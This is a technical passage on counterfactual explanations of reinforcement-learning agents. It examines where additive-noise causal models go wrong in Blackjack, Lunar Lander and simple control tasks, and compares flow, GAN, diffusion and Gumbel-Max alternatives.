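In the human study, eight experienced strategy-game players predicted what would happen next in a game. They gave eight correct answers out of eight when shown the causal models, and four out of eight when shown SHAP values, a widely used feature score based on Shapley values. The study was too small for a firm comparison. Neither result shows whether a counterfactual score is correct, because both concern what the agent did, not what it would have done in a different state.

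### Choosing the size of the change

In the worked example, the score for $S_1$ was $5.88 + 8\delta$ for an increase. For a decrease of the same size, it is $5.88 - 8\delta$ as long as $\delta$ is below 0.735, so the average of the two is 5.88 and doesn't depend on $\delta$. Wang and colleagues plot a score that rises linearly with $\delta$, so they seem to have used only increases there.

For a smooth policy, the score approaches the size of the derivative as $\delta$ shrinks. A case study in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* uses derivatives directly and so needs no $\delta$, although it differentiates the next state, rather than the action, with respect to the present state. It reports that its explanations varied 82% less between nearby states than those from random attribution, a weak baseline.

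Derivatives don't help when the agent switches between fixed actions, because they are zero everywhere except at the switch. For the car, the averaged score is $e_{\max}/\delta$ when the car is within $\delta$ of the switching point, and zero elsewhere. Doubling $\delta$ halves the peak and doubles the length of road over which the score is positive. Wang and colleagues see the same pattern in their sensitivity analysis and attribute the peak's height solely to the division by $\delta$. The figure of 0.502 therefore shows only that the agent switched actions. It would be more useful to report how far the car was from the switching point.

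Wang and colleagues advise making $\delta$ as small as computationally feasible, but warn that too small a change may fail to alter the action. Their appendices set $\delta$ to 0.1 of each feature's range in the irrigation and car experiments, but the sensitivity analysis gives 0.01 as the value for continuous features. In Blackjack, the smallest possible change is one point, which is large compared with a maximum total of 21. Wang and colleagues report that the general shape of the curves stays similar for different values of $\delta$ in Blackjack and Lunar Lander.

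Because scores with different $\delta$ are not comparable, they suggest dividing all scores by the highest score for any feature at any step. This makes the shapes of the curves easier to compare but removes information about their size, because the highest score is always 1, even in a trajectory where every feature had only a tiny effect.

A large $\delta$ can also produce impossible states. Rainfall on the irrigation day was 0.07, so lowering it by 0.1 makes it negative. The equations still return a number for that state, and the average includes it.

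### Errors along the chain

The temporal score applies the same fitted equations repeatedly, so it can turn small errors into large ones. Researchers know this problem well from world models, which predict how an environment will develop and feed each prediction into the next. Suppose each step adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$, and the dynamics can multiply an existing error by at most $L$. After $H$ steps, the total error is at most

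$$\varepsilon\left(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1}\right) = \varepsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound with the same rate of growth. After 20 steps, the error can reach about $187\,\varepsilon$ if $L = 1.2$ and $20\,\varepsilon$ if $L = 1$, but only $1.4\,\varepsilon$ if $L = 0.3$. In the irrigated field, humidity behaves like the $L = 0.3$ case because only 0.3 of it carries over to the next day. Crop weight carries over in full, so its errors add up.

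*SmallWorlds* (2025) found both growing and shrinking errors in tests of world models. MoSim, which predicts each state only from the one before, had low error at first, but its error then grew exponentially. In a task with a spinning object, errors fell over time, probably because the object came to rest and became easy to predict.

Residuals give a counterfactual chain an advantage over these forecasts. Let $\Delta_t$ be the difference between the counterfactual state and the logged state $s_t$, and suppose for simplicity that the fitted function $\hat f$ includes the agent's response. Adding the residual back at each step gives

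$$\Delta_{t+1} = \hat f(s_t + \Delta_t) - \hat f(s_t)$$

As with a single equation, only errors in the response to the change affect the result.

Those errors can still be serious. Suppose 95% of a change carries over to the next step, but the regression estimates 90%. After 20 steps, 36% of the original change remains, while the model predicts 12%. The two values might be hard to tell apart from one-step predictions. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) similarly warns that a model can look acceptable on standard prediction measures and still lead a planner to prefer the wrong action.

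The chain also depends on the mechanisms staying the same over time, the assumption that let the analyst pool all the days in one regression. *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces* (2023) notes that a similar causal model of sequential decisions implicitly assumes stationary transitions and no unobserved confounders.

A real crop could violate both assumptions. It might respond strongly to water early in the season and hardly at all just before harvest. A regression on all the days together would give an average response, which would be too weak at the start and too strong at the end. One remedy is to include the day as a parent in each equation. *CausalXRL* similarly adds elapsed time as a variable, to avoid treating two things as cause and effect just because they happen at the same stage of a game.

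Unobserved warmth could cause a different error if it lasts for several days. Warmth yesterday would have made yesterday's crop heavier, and today would probably be warm too. The regression would attribute part of today's warm-weather growth to yesterday's crop weight. If it estimated that any extra weight is multiplied by 1.02 each day, when the true factor is 1, the chain would overstate the effect on the crop by 22% after ten days.

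In Lunar Lander, an engine that turns the craft in the air may hardly move it once both legs are on the ground. A linear equation has the same slopes in both situations, so a chain that crosses the moment of landing would carry changes forward incorrectly. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists the timing of contact among the small inaccuracies that can build up over a long sequence of predictions.

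The recovered noise may also become less relevant as the counterfactual path diverges from the logged one. *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi, Lally and colleagues, 2024) shows that the logged path may eventually stop influencing the counterfactual one. The analysis then describes what would happen in general under the new actions, not what would have happened in the logged case. The paper's counterfactual models prevent this by keeping the logged path's influence above a set level.

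An additive-noise model never loses this influence, because it adds the logged residual at every step, however far the counterfactual has moved from the logged trajectory. In such a model, a gust of wind that pushed the spacecraft sideways at one height would push it by exactly the same amount at any other height, or on the ground. The analyst can refit the equations on resampled trajectories and stop the chain where the refitted models disagree, but this doesn't test the assumption about the gust, because every refitted model makes it.

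## When chance in the environment does not simply add

Under additive noise, a given random draw shifts a variable by the same amount in every state. Of Wang and colleagues' four environments, Blackjack and Lunar Lander break this assumption, and the other two cannot test it. Their irrigation simulator adds a random bonus to the crop's weight, so the assumption holds by construction, and their equations for the car's motion contain no randomness. Good results in either of these two environments show only that the regressions fit.

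### Luck that matters more in some states

Suppose the parents affect how much luck matters:

$$V = f(\mathrm{Pa}) + g(\mathrm{Pa})\,U$$

Here $g$ is positive, and $U$ is independent of the parents and averages zero. A regression still finds $f$, because $g(\mathrm{pa})\,U$ averages zero at any parent values. For a logged case, the residual is $v - f(\mathrm{pa}) = g(\mathrm{pa})\,u$. The analyst adds it to the new prediction and gets $f(\mathrm{pa}') + g(\mathrm{pa})\,u$, but the correct value is $f(\mathrm{pa}') + g(\mathrm{pa}')\,u$. The correct value therefore differs from the prediction by

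$$\left[g(\mathrm{pa}') - g(\mathrm{pa})\right]u$$

(If $U$ has a mean of $\mu$ instead of zero, $u - \mu$ takes the place of $u$.)

This error averages zero over many cases, so the additive model still predicts average effects correctly. But it can be wrong about a single decision, which involved one particular $u$. Making the change in the feature smaller doesn't fix this, because an importance score divides by the size of the change, and the error in the score approaches $u$ times the slope of $g$.

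In the irrigated field, suppose the bonus still averages 0.015 but its spread is proportional to humidity $H$, so the bonus equals $0.015 + 0.1\,H\,U$, with $U$ between −1 and 1. The recovered bonus on the irrigation day was 0.0114, which is 0.0036 below average. At a humidity of 0.12, this means $u = -0.3$. At 0.22, the same value of $u$ would have put the bonus 0.0066 below average. The additive model predicts that damper air would have made the crop 0.0007 heavier, but the crop would actually have been 0.0023 lighter.

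### A card in Blackjack

Wang and colleagues interpret the noise in the player's hand as the card just drawn. This is right for some hands, up to a constant. A player with a hard total (one without an ace counted as 11) of 11 or more adds the card's value, counting any new ace as 1. The deck is infinite, so the average card is worth $85/13 = 6.54$, and the residual is the card's value minus 6.54.

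Soft hands, which contain an ace counted as 11, behave differently. If the total would exceed 21, the ace counts as 1 instead, which lowers the total by ten. Suppose a player holds soft 17 (an ace and a 6), draws a 4 and reaches 21. What would the total have been if the player had held soft 18 and drawn the same card?

An ideal regression predicts the average next hand. The table gives the total after each card. Four of the 13 ranks (10, jack, queen and king) count as ten.

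| Card | A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Ten-valued | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From soft 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 216/13 = 16.62 |
| From soft 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 219/13 = 16.85 |

The residual is $21 - 16.62 = 4.38$. Adding it to 16.85 gives 21.2, an impossible total. With the actual card, the player would have had 12, because $11 + 7 + 4 = 22$ exceeds 21 and the ace then counts as 1. Under the additive model, one more point would have raised the next hand by 0.2, but it would actually have lowered it by 9. The error also affects the explanation of the next decision, since a player with 21 sticks and a player with hard 12 usually draws again.

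The recovered "luck" of 4.38 measures how far the new total is above the average for a draw from soft 17, rather than the card itself. The same card can be the best draw from one hand and the worst from another, so a 4 leaves a residual of 4.38 from soft 17, −4.85 from soft 18 and −2.54 from hard 12. From soft 17, a 5 is only one point higher than a 4, but its residual is −4.62.

Wang and colleagues remark that raising the previous hand by one has the same outcome as drawing a card one point higher. This is true in blackjack, where soft 17 with a 5 and soft 18 with a 4 both make 12, but their additive equation does not give the two changes the same outcome.

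Each card value leads to a different total, so someone who knows the rules can work out from the log which card was drawn. This can't be done from the totals alone, because from soft 18 nine totals are equally likely, and their frequencies don't show which one results from drawing a 4.

### Contacts, thresholds and limits

Two features of Lunar Lander's state record whether each leg is touching the ground, as 0 or 1. Suppose a leg had a 50% chance of contact in the logged state and did touch, but would have had a 10% chance in the altered state. The residual is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, and adding it to the altered state's prediction gives a contact value of $0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6$. If the altered chance were 90%, the result would be 1.4.

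A more sensible model has a hidden number, uniform between 0 and 1, with contact whenever the number falls below the chance of contact. Contact was logged when that chance was 50%, so the number must have been below 0.5. In the 90% state, contact would therefore be certain. In the 10% state, contact would require a number below 0.1, so the model can only give a probability of contact, which is $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$.

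Wang and colleagues fit leg contact with a straight line, which adds another error. Suppose the line's slope for the craft's angle is 0.5 per radian. Tilting the craft by 0.1 radians then raises the contact reading by 0.05 at every height, including high above the surface, where contact is impossible. If the analyst passes this state to the trained policy, it receives a fractional contact reading that never occurred in training. These readings may explain part of the gap between the causal and saliency scores for the angle.

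The additive-noise model can also fail when a variable's range is limited. For example, a moisture gauge might read at most 1, in soil where chance raises or lowers the moisture by 0.2 with equal probability. When the expected moisture is 0.9, the gauge reads 0.7 or 1.0, for an average of 0.85. When it is 0.7, the gauge reads 0.5 or 0.9, for an average of 0.7. If the gauge read 0.9 in the drier soil, subtracting the average gives a noise term of 0.2, so the model predicts a reading of $0.85 + 0.2 = 1.05$ in the wetter soil, which is off the scale. For a reading of 1.0 in the wetter soil, the model predicts 0.85 in the drier soil, but the correct value is 0.9.

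The car's speed also has a limit, $v_{\max}$, but Wang and colleagues' linear equation for velocity has no cap. Under that equation, if a car at top speed had been going slightly slower one step earlier, its current speed would be lower by the same amount, although one more step of acceleration might make up the difference.

### Two random draws in one engine

Oleg Klimov's source code for Lunar Lander, *lunar_lander.py*, shows exactly how chance enters a landing. At every step the program draws two random numbers, $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, each between −1 and 1. If the main engine fires while the craft has a tilt of $\theta$, the push on the craft is proportional to

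$$\text{horizontal: } -(4 + 2\varepsilon_1)\sin\theta + \varepsilon_2\cos\theta$$

$$\text{vertical: } (4 + 2\varepsilon_1)\cos\theta + \varepsilon_2\sin\theta$$

The thrust along the craft's axis can therefore be 50% above or below its average. The side engines use the same two draws in a different formula.

The random draws have no effect when no engine fires. Suppose the agent fired the main engine and got an unusually weak burn, and we ask what would have happened if it had done nothing. An additive model still subtracts the missing thrust, even though the engine is now off. If the agent instead coasted and we ask what would have happened if it had fired, the log contains no information about the draws, so the thrust could have been anything from half to one and a half times the average. The additive model, however, finds a residual of about zero and predicts an average burn with no uncertainty.

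The additive model can also fail when a counterfactual changes the craft's tilt. In an upright craft, the vertical push depends only on $\varepsilon_1$. If $\varepsilon_1 = 0$ and $\varepsilon_2 = 1$, the vertical residual is zero, and the additive model predicts a vertical push of 3.51 at a tilt of 0.5 radians. The actual push would have been 3.99, because a tilted craft turns part of $\varepsilon_2$ into lift. No regression for vertical speed alone could recover this difference, since the upright craft's vertical speed does not depend on $\varepsilon_2$.

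While the craft is in flight, an analyst who knows the formulas can solve the equations for its horizontal and vertical speeds together and recover both random draws from a single burn. Treating the two speeds as one vector works here because the code supplies the form of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues fit each speed separately, which discards the information the two speeds provide together.

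### Hidden causes that two features share

Subtraction can survive a hidden cause of two features if neither feature influences the other. Once there is an arrow between them, the regression mixes the hidden cause's effect with the arrow's. For a roughly linear relation between humidity $H$ and crop weight $C$, with true slope $\beta$,

$$\text{fitted slope} = \beta + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(U_H, U_C)}{\mathrm{Var}(H)}$$

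where the rest of the variation in humidity is unrelated to $U_C$.

On the irrigation day, $\beta$ is about 0.007. Suppose each unit of unrecorded heat lowers humidity by 0.1 and adds 0.005 to the crop's weight, and heat accounts for a quarter of the variance in humidity. The second term is then −0.0125, and the fitted slope is about −0.0055. The model would predict that damp air harms the crop, when it actually helps. The residuals would also be wrong, because the humidity slope already includes part of heat's effect on weight.

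Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove that an instrument can solve this problem. An instrument is a variable that affects the outcome only through the parent in question and is independent of the outcome's noise. Their theorem assumes that the parent and the instrument each take a finite number of values, that the mechanism is smooth and monotone in the noise, and that every combination of noise and parent values is possible. The instrument must also have at least as many values as the parent and influence it strongly. In the simulated field, rainfall would qualify as an instrument for humidity once both were sorted into bins. In a real field it probably would not, because rain waters the crop directly and tends to come with cooler weather.

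In Lunar Lander, the terrain is a shared cause of this kind. The program generates random ground for each landing and flattens it only around the pad. The state includes the craft's height relative to the pad but not the shape of the ground below. Away from the pad, a hidden hill stops the craft at a greater height and switches on its leg sensors. A regression of leg contact on height averages over hills and valleys, although each landing had only one terrain.

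### Hidden causes that last

The terrain also stays the same throughout a landing, so its effect on one step tends to recur on the next. An optional wind, which is off by default, behaves similarly because it follows a slow wave from a random starting point. The state does not include the wind.

Suppose a steady side wind adds $w$ to the craft's sideways speed at every step, and $w$ varies between landings. The craft starts at rest, so its speed is $10w$ at step 10 and $11w$ at step 11. The second speed is always 1.1 times the first, so regressing it on the first gives a slope of 1.1 and no residual. But if something had made the craft faster by 1 at step 10, it would have been faster by 1 at step 11, not by the 1.1 that the fitted model predicts. The regression has attributed the wind's effect to the earlier speed, so abduction cannot recover the wind from the residual.

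Adding history to the regression improves its forecasts but makes its counterfactuals worse. With the previous speed as an extra parent, the equation $v_{t+1} = 2v_t - v_{t-1}$ predicts the next speed perfectly under any steady wind. Its slope for the present speed is 2 because it uses the latest change in speed as a measure of the wind. Imposing a higher present speed therefore changes the prediction as if the wind were stronger.

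A better approach estimates the lasting cause from the log and then holds it fixed. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual-Based Data Augmentation*, do this for medical patients who respond differently to the same treatment. Their mechanism is

$$S_{t+1} = f(S_t, A_t, \theta_C, U_{t+1})$$

where $\theta_C$ is a hidden factor that stays constant for each patient. A recurrent neural network estimates it from a window of the patient's recent states and treatments. For Lunar Lander, $\theta_C$ could represent the wind or the ground in one landing, provided that the earlier steps reveal it. A craft that has not yet touched the surface has learned nothing about a hill below.

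Even separate trajectories can share a hidden cause. In earlier versions of Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*, the wind carried on from one landing to the next, so holding out whole trajectories would not have made consecutive landings independent. The documentation's version history records a fix that resets the wind's starting point at the beginning of each landing.

### Fitting the spread or a curve

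When the size of the luck varies, the most direct remedy is a location-scale model, which fits $g$ as well as $f$. The analyst multiplies the residual by $g(\mathrm{pa}')/g(\mathrm{pa})$ before adding it to the new prediction. In the field where the size of the luck depends on humidity, this gives the correct crop weight of 0.4377, whereas the additive model gives 0.4407.

Immer, Schultheiss and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability and Estimation of Causal Location-Scale Noise Models*, fit the two functions together by maximum likelihood, treating the noise as normally distributed. This is harder than least squares because the likelihood is not concave in the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, so a search for its maximum may stop at a point that isn't the maximum. They use $\mu/\sigma^2$ and $-1/(2\sigma^2)$ as the unknowns instead. The likelihood is then concave if each unknown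 is a weighted sum of functions chosen in advance, with constraints that keep the variance positive. If the analyst has chosen the right functions, the estimates converge to the true values under standard technical conditions. With a neural network, the analyst doesn't need to choose the functions but loses this guarantee.

Immer and colleagues tested whether their method could tell which of two variables causes the other, and the neural network version fitted by likelihood made no mistakes on five synthetic datasets. That result is encouraging about the fitting, but a counterfactual also needs an accurate ratio of spreads, $g(\mathrm{pa}')/g(\mathrm{pa})$. With 50 comparable cases and normal noise, an estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 10%, and the ratio of two such estimates by about 14%. *On the pitfalls of Gaussian likelihood scoring for causal discovery* (2022) also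 points out that allowing the spread to vary can only raise the likelihood score, so a better fit doesn't prove that the spread really varies.

The method fails where $g$ is zero. For example, the trajectory of a coasting spacecraft contains no information about its engine's random draws. Where $g$ is close to zero, dividing by it turns tiny regression errors into very large noise estimates.

A post-nonlinear model, $V = h(g(\mathrm{Pa}) + U)$, suits cases where luck is additive on a transformed scale of $V$. Suppose a plant weighs 10 grams on average in dry air and 20 in damp air, and luck multiplies its weight. A dry plant that weighs 15 grams has a luck factor of 1.5, so it would have weighed 30 grams in damp air. An additive-noise model would instead add the plant's 5-gram excess to the damp average and predict 25 grams. If the analyst knows that luck multiplies, taking logarithms of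 the weights before fitting makes it additive.

An S-shaped $h$ can keep a variable between 0 and 1. With a logistic curve, an increase in $g + U$ that raises humidity from 0.5 to 0.73 would raise it from 0.9 only to 0.96. But $h$ must be invertible, so this works for a variable that approaches its limit without reaching it, not for a gauge that stays at exactly 1. If the curve is unknown, the analyst has to estimate it along with $g$. Ordinary regression is not enough, because the average of $h(g + U)$ generally differs from $h$ applied to the average of $g + U$.

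### Flows and adversarial networks

Normalizing flows are neural networks that convert data into noise and back without losing information. Training maximizes the probability the network assigns to the logged data. To compute a counterfactual, the analyst runs the logged case through the network to get its noise, changes a feature and runs the network in reverse. *Causal Autoregressive Flows* (Khemakhem, 2020) used this procedure with flows that correspond to additive and location-scale noise.

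Javaloy, Sánchez-Martín and Valera (2023), in *Causal normalizing flows*, extend it to a much wider class. If their flow matches the distribution of the data, it recovers each noise term up to an invertible relabelling, which is enough for correct counterfactuals. They assume that:

- the analyst knows at least the causal order of the variables;
- the graph has no cycles;
- the noise terms are independent of one another;
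- each mechanism is smooth and invertible in its noise.

Each variable in the flow also increases with its own noise term, so the result relies on the same property as the uniqueness theorem for monotone noise.

In tests on a simulated system with nine variables, Javaloy and colleagues' flow and Khemakhem's flow fitted the data equally well, but the first had a counterfactual error of 0.01 and the second 0.08. Javaloy and colleagues built the known graph into their network, while Khemakhem's flow had only the order of the variables and could learn dependencies that do not exist. Javaloy and colleagues also warn that a model fitted by maximum likelihood can miss a hidden shared cause, because the fitting includes no check that the recovered noise terms are independent. *Learning Structural Causal Models from Ordering* (Le, Do and Tran, 2024) uses a related flow that reduces the computation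 needed for counterfactuals in large systems and also recovers the noise up to relabelling.

Flows need continuous data, so for a yes-or-no feature such as leg contact, Javaloy and colleagues add a random number between 0 and 1 to each value. Rounding down recovers the original. The counterfactual for a single case then depends on the random number added. Averaged over many random numbers, an ideal flow gives the leg in the earlier example a 20% chance of contact, the same as the threshold model.

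Wang and colleagues mention another replacement for additive noise, a bidirectional conditional generative adversarial network (GAN), which Lu and colleagues had already used. Its generator produces a next state from a state, an action and a noise value, while an encoder recovers the noise from an observed transition. A third network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the encoder's combinations of inputs and outputs from the generator's, while the other two learn to make them indistinguishable. To compute a counterfactual, the analyst gives the generator the recovered noise and a different action.

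Lu and colleagues require the next state to be strictly monotone in the noise, and suggest enforcing this with positive network weights. Wang and colleagues suggest the GAN without this condition. Without monotonicity, the network can match the logs perfectly and still give wrong counterfactuals, as Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman warn about deep generative models in general. Lu and colleagues' encoder also takes only the next state as input. A crop weight of 0.44 is compatible with any bonus until one knows the previous weight, the water and the weather, so an analyst should give the encoder the next state's parents as well. A GAN also provides no probability for the logged data, which makes it harder than a flow to compare with other models.

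None of these replacements solves the Blackjack problem:

| Method | Hand after drawing the same card from soft 18 |
|---|---|
| Additive noise | 21.2 |
| Location-scale noise | 21.4 |
| Any model that fits the logs and is monotone in the noise | 21 |
| Rules of the game | 12 |

The location-scale answer is slightly worse than the additive one because totals vary a little more from soft 18 than from soft 17 (standard deviations of 2.60 and 2.53). A monotone model matches the best result from soft 17 with the best from soft 18, but the 4 gives the best result from soft 17 and the worst from soft 18. More data or a larger network would therefore bring a flow closer to 21, when the correct total is 12. The practical solution is to log the card and include it as a variable, or to write the rules into the equation.

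### Predicting the altered outcome from the logged one

A model can also learn counterfactuals without ever computing a noise value. Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, do this with counterfactual world models. Besides the state and action that an ordinary world model takes as input, theirs receives a logged transition $(\hat s, \hat a, \hat s')$ and predicts

$$p(s' \mid s, a, \hat s, \hat a, \hat s')$$

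which is the outcome of the new state and action under the luck of the logged transition. It edits a recorded outcome where an ordinary model would generate a new one.

Training such a model directly requires pairs of transitions with different states or actions but the same environmental noise. A simulator can produce them by replaying its random numbers. In Blackjack, for example, drawing a 4 turns soft 17 into 21 and soft 18 into 12, and these two transitions would form one pair. A model trained on enough such pairs could learn the right answer without assuming that the noise is additive or monotone. Ordinary logs contain no such pairs, because they record each moment with only one state and action.

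Replaying the same random numbers doesn't always preserve the luck the analyst has in mind. It does in Lunar Lander, because the program generates two random numbers at every step, whether or not an engine fires. In Blackjack, if the player is changed to stick instead of draw, the next card in the sequence may go to the dealer, and the analyst has to decide whether that counts as the same luck.

When no pairs are available, Kim and colleagues train an ordinary diffusion model, which generates a next state by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. They run it backwards from the logged outcome to find a starting point, then forwards from that point with a different action. This method needs only ordinary logs, but several mechanisms can again fit the same data. Their theorem guarantees correct counterfactuals for some causal model consistent with the environment's transition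 probabilities, but not necessarily for the true one.

Kim and colleagues use counterfactuals to train agents, by comparing the reward an agent received with what other actions would have earned under the same luck. They prove that the choice among consistent causal models does not bias the training, although it affects how noisy the training signal is. Explaining a logged decision requires more than choosing any consistent model, because two such models can lead to different explanations of the same action.

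They tested the diffusion method on Chrome's dinosaur game, in which the player jumps over or ducks under randomly generated obstacles. When the model predicted the outcome of a different action, it changed the obstacles about a quarter as much as an ordinary world model did, measured by average pixel difference. Agents trained with its predictions hit 3.8% of obstacles, against 7.9% for agents trained with the ordinary model, though the second figure varied widely between runs. The obstacles appear regardless of what the player does, so copying them from the recording is correct. A game in which chance and action interact, as the card drawn and a soft hand do in blackjack, would be a harder test.

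Kim and colleagues also distinguish noise that a transition reveals from noise that stays hidden. A transition reveals additive and location-scale noise, but not the outcome of a gamble the agent did not take. The burn of an engine that never fired is also hidden, and in that case a counterfactual world model should predict a range of outcomes. Unobserved causes that persist from step to step, such as the wind in Lunar Lander, violate the method's assumption that noise is independent at each step. Kim and colleagues leave such causes to future work.

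## When the action is a discrete or random choice

Wang and colleagues use the additive-noise equation for the action as well as for the state features. This can work for an agent that pours a measured amount of water and varies it slightly, but it works badly for one that picks its action from a list.

Take an agent that chooses between actions 0 and 1. It picks action 1 with probability 0.3 in state A and 0.8 in state B, so an ideal regression predicts 0.3 and 0.8. Suppose the agent picked action 1 in state A, and we want to know what it would have done in state B. The residual is $1 - 0.3 = 0.7$, and adding it to the prediction for state B gives $0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5$, which is not an action. If the agent had picked action 0 in state A, the residual would be −0.3 and the result would be 0.5, which is not an action either.

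The average of these answers is still correct, since $0.3 \times 1.5 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. But the model adds 0.5 to the logged action whichever action that was, so the importance score is the same after either choice, and abduction provides no information here beyond the average effect.

A threshold gives only valid values, as it did for the lander's leg contact. In the general form that Oberst and Sontag (2019) describe in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, the agent picks action 1 whenever a hidden number $U$, uniform between 0 and 1, is at most the probability of action 1 in that state. If that probability is 0.3 in state A and 0.8 in state B, an agent that picked action 1 in state A had a $U$ of at most 0.3, so it would certainly have picked action 1 in state B. An agent that picked action 0 in state A had a $U$ between 0.3 and 1, so it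 would have switched to action 1 in state B with probability (0.8 − 0.3)/0.7 = 5/7.

This mechanism is monotone, meaning that a change of state that makes action 1 more likely overall never changes the action from 1 to 0 in any single case. For a variable with two values, this assumption is enough to determine the counterfactual.

Wang and colleagues suggest averaging the counterfactual action over the possible noise values, which gives 1 and 5/7 here. With more than two actions, the average can be meaningless. Suppose we number the lander's actions 0 for doing nothing, 1 for the left engine, 2 for the main engine and 3 for the right engine. If the agent is equally likely to fire the left or the right engine, the average is 2, the main engine. Reporting the probability that the agent would have acted differently is safer.

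### Policies without randomness

Many trained agents always act the same way in the same state. For example, a deep Q-network agent normally takes the action with the highest Q-value. The true noise in its action is then zero, so any residual is regression error.

The error is largest when the policy is a step function. Suppose the car travels a road of length 1, accelerating at 1 until halfway and then braking at −1. If the log records positions evenly along the road, the least-squares line for the action is $3D - 1.5$, where $D$ is the distance to the goal. This line explains 75% of the variance in the action, which might seem like a good fit. The table shows the actions it predicts if the car had been 0.1 closer to the goal.

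| Logged distance | Logged action | Residual | Additive counterfactual | Actual policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 0.52 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.70 | −1 |
| 0.40 | −1 | −0.70 | −1.30 | −1 |

The effect exists only at the switching point, but the line spreads it over the whole road. The line's residual also jumps from nearly 1 to nearly −1 as the car passes halfway.

A classifier, such as a decision tree, suits this policy better because it predicts one of the allowed actions. It can locate the switching point from a log like this one to within the gap between two neighbouring positions. Adding back a residual would still be a mistake. Suppose the classifier puts the switch at 0.47, and the log shows the car braking at 0.48. The classifier predicts 1 there, so the residual is −2. Adding that residual back would give $1 - 2 = -1$ at a distance of 0.60, although the car would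 accelerate there, and −3 at 0.40.

An analyst who knows the policy is deterministic should set the action's noise to zero. The fitted model will then fail to reproduce some logged actions, and each failure marks a state where the fitted rule is wrong. Querying the policy directly, where possible, avoids these errors.

### Randomness that comes from code

An agent's random choices come from a program, so an analyst may be able to read how it makes them. The program does not always use a threshold. Oberst and Sontag generate data in a simulated hospital with a policy that takes a random alternative to its preferred action 5% of the time. A Blackjack player could deviate at the same rate, preferring to draw in state A and to stick in state B. A natural program for this player first decides at random whether to deviate, then looks up the preferred action.

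If the player drew in state A, it was following its preference, so with the same random numbers it would have stuck in state B. If it stuck in state A, it was deviating, so it would also have deviated in state B, by drawing.

| Logged action in state A | Chance of sticking in B, from the program | Chance of sticking in B, from a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Draw | 100% | 95% |
| Stick | 0% | 100% |

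After a deviation, the threshold mechanism gives the opposite of the right answer. But both mechanisms make the player stick in state B 95% of the time, so no one could tell from a log of its play which mechanism produced it.

If the random draw was pure chance, a user may care more about how likely the agent is to take each action than about what the same draw would have produced in another state. In the earlier example, the analyst can then report that the probability of action 1 rises from 0.3 to 0.8, without assuming anything about the noise.

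### Three or more actions

A threshold extends easily to actions with a natural order, such as a low, medium or high dose of water. The mechanism divides the range from 0 to 1 into one interval per dose, in order, and picks the dose whose interval contains $U$. When the actions have no natural order, the analyst has to invent one, and the answer can depend on which order the analyst chooses.

Oberst and Sontag show this with four outcomes, which we can treat as an agent's actions. Their probabilities are 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20 in state A, and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50 in state B. Suppose the agent picked action 2 in state A. If the intervals are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, $U$ was between 0.25 and 0.50, so the agent would certainly have picked action 3 in state B. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, $U$ was in the same range, but the agent would certainly have picked action 4.

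Action 3 is a strange answer. Moving to state B made it less likely and left action 2 as likely as before, so why would the agent have switched from 2 to 3? Oberst and Sontag propose a condition, counterfactual stability, that excludes such switches. Let $p_j$ and $p'_j$ be the probabilities of action $j$ in the logged and altered states, and let $i$ be the logged action. The counterfactual action cannot be $j$ if

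$$\frac{p'_i}{p_i} \ge \frac{p'_j}{p_j}$$

The agent switches only to an action whose probability has grown relative to the logged action's. Here the ratios for actions 1 to 4 are 0, 1, 0.83 and 2.5, so the agent would have stayed with action 2 or switched to action 4.

### The Gumbel-Max mechanism

Oberst and Sontag's mechanism satisfies this condition by giving each action its own noise term:

$$A = \arg\max_j \left(\log p_j + G_j\right), \qquad G_j = -\log(-\log U_j)$$

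The $U_j$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so each $G_j$ has a standard Gumbel distribution. Picking the action with the highest total reproduces the probabilities $p_j$ exactly. For a counterfactual, the analyst keeps the $G_j$ and replaces the probabilities. The table shows this for one possible set of noise values.

| Action | Probability in A | Probability in B | Noise | Total in A | Total in B |
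|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.2 | −1.19 | −∞ |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.5 | **0.11** | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.9 | −0.30 | −0.49 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.0 | −0.61 | **0.31** |

With these values, the agent picks action 2 in state A and would have picked action 4 in state B. Action 3 could not have overtaken action 2, because action 3's total fell and action 2's stayed the same.

A log normally records the action but not the noise. Oberst and Sontag therefore draw many sets of noise values, discard those that would not have produced the logged action, and recompute the choice with the rest. (They also give a faster method that discards nothing.) The probability that the agent would have repeated its action also has an exact formula, which follows from the Gumbel distribution when $p'_i$ is above zero:

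$$P(A' = i \mid A = i) = \frac{1}{\sum_j \max\left(p_j,\; \frac{p_i}{p'_i}\,p'_j\right)}$$

In the example this is $1/(0.25 + 0.25 + 0.30 + 0.50)$, or 77%, which leaves 23% for action 4. With only two actions, counterfactual stability implies monotonicity, so the mechanism gives the same values as the threshold, 1 and 5/7.

Oberst and Sontag designed the mechanism for the next state rather than the action. In their simulated hospital, standard estimates wrongly rated a learned treatment policy above the policy that produced the data. They computed what would have happened to each of 1,000 patients under the learned policy. About 10% had died but would have left hospital alive according to the fitted model. One of these patients had dangerously low glucose when the learned policy would have stopped treatment. The model did not include glucose, so it predicted a quick discharge, and examining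 that error revealed the omission.

### Objections to counterfactual stability

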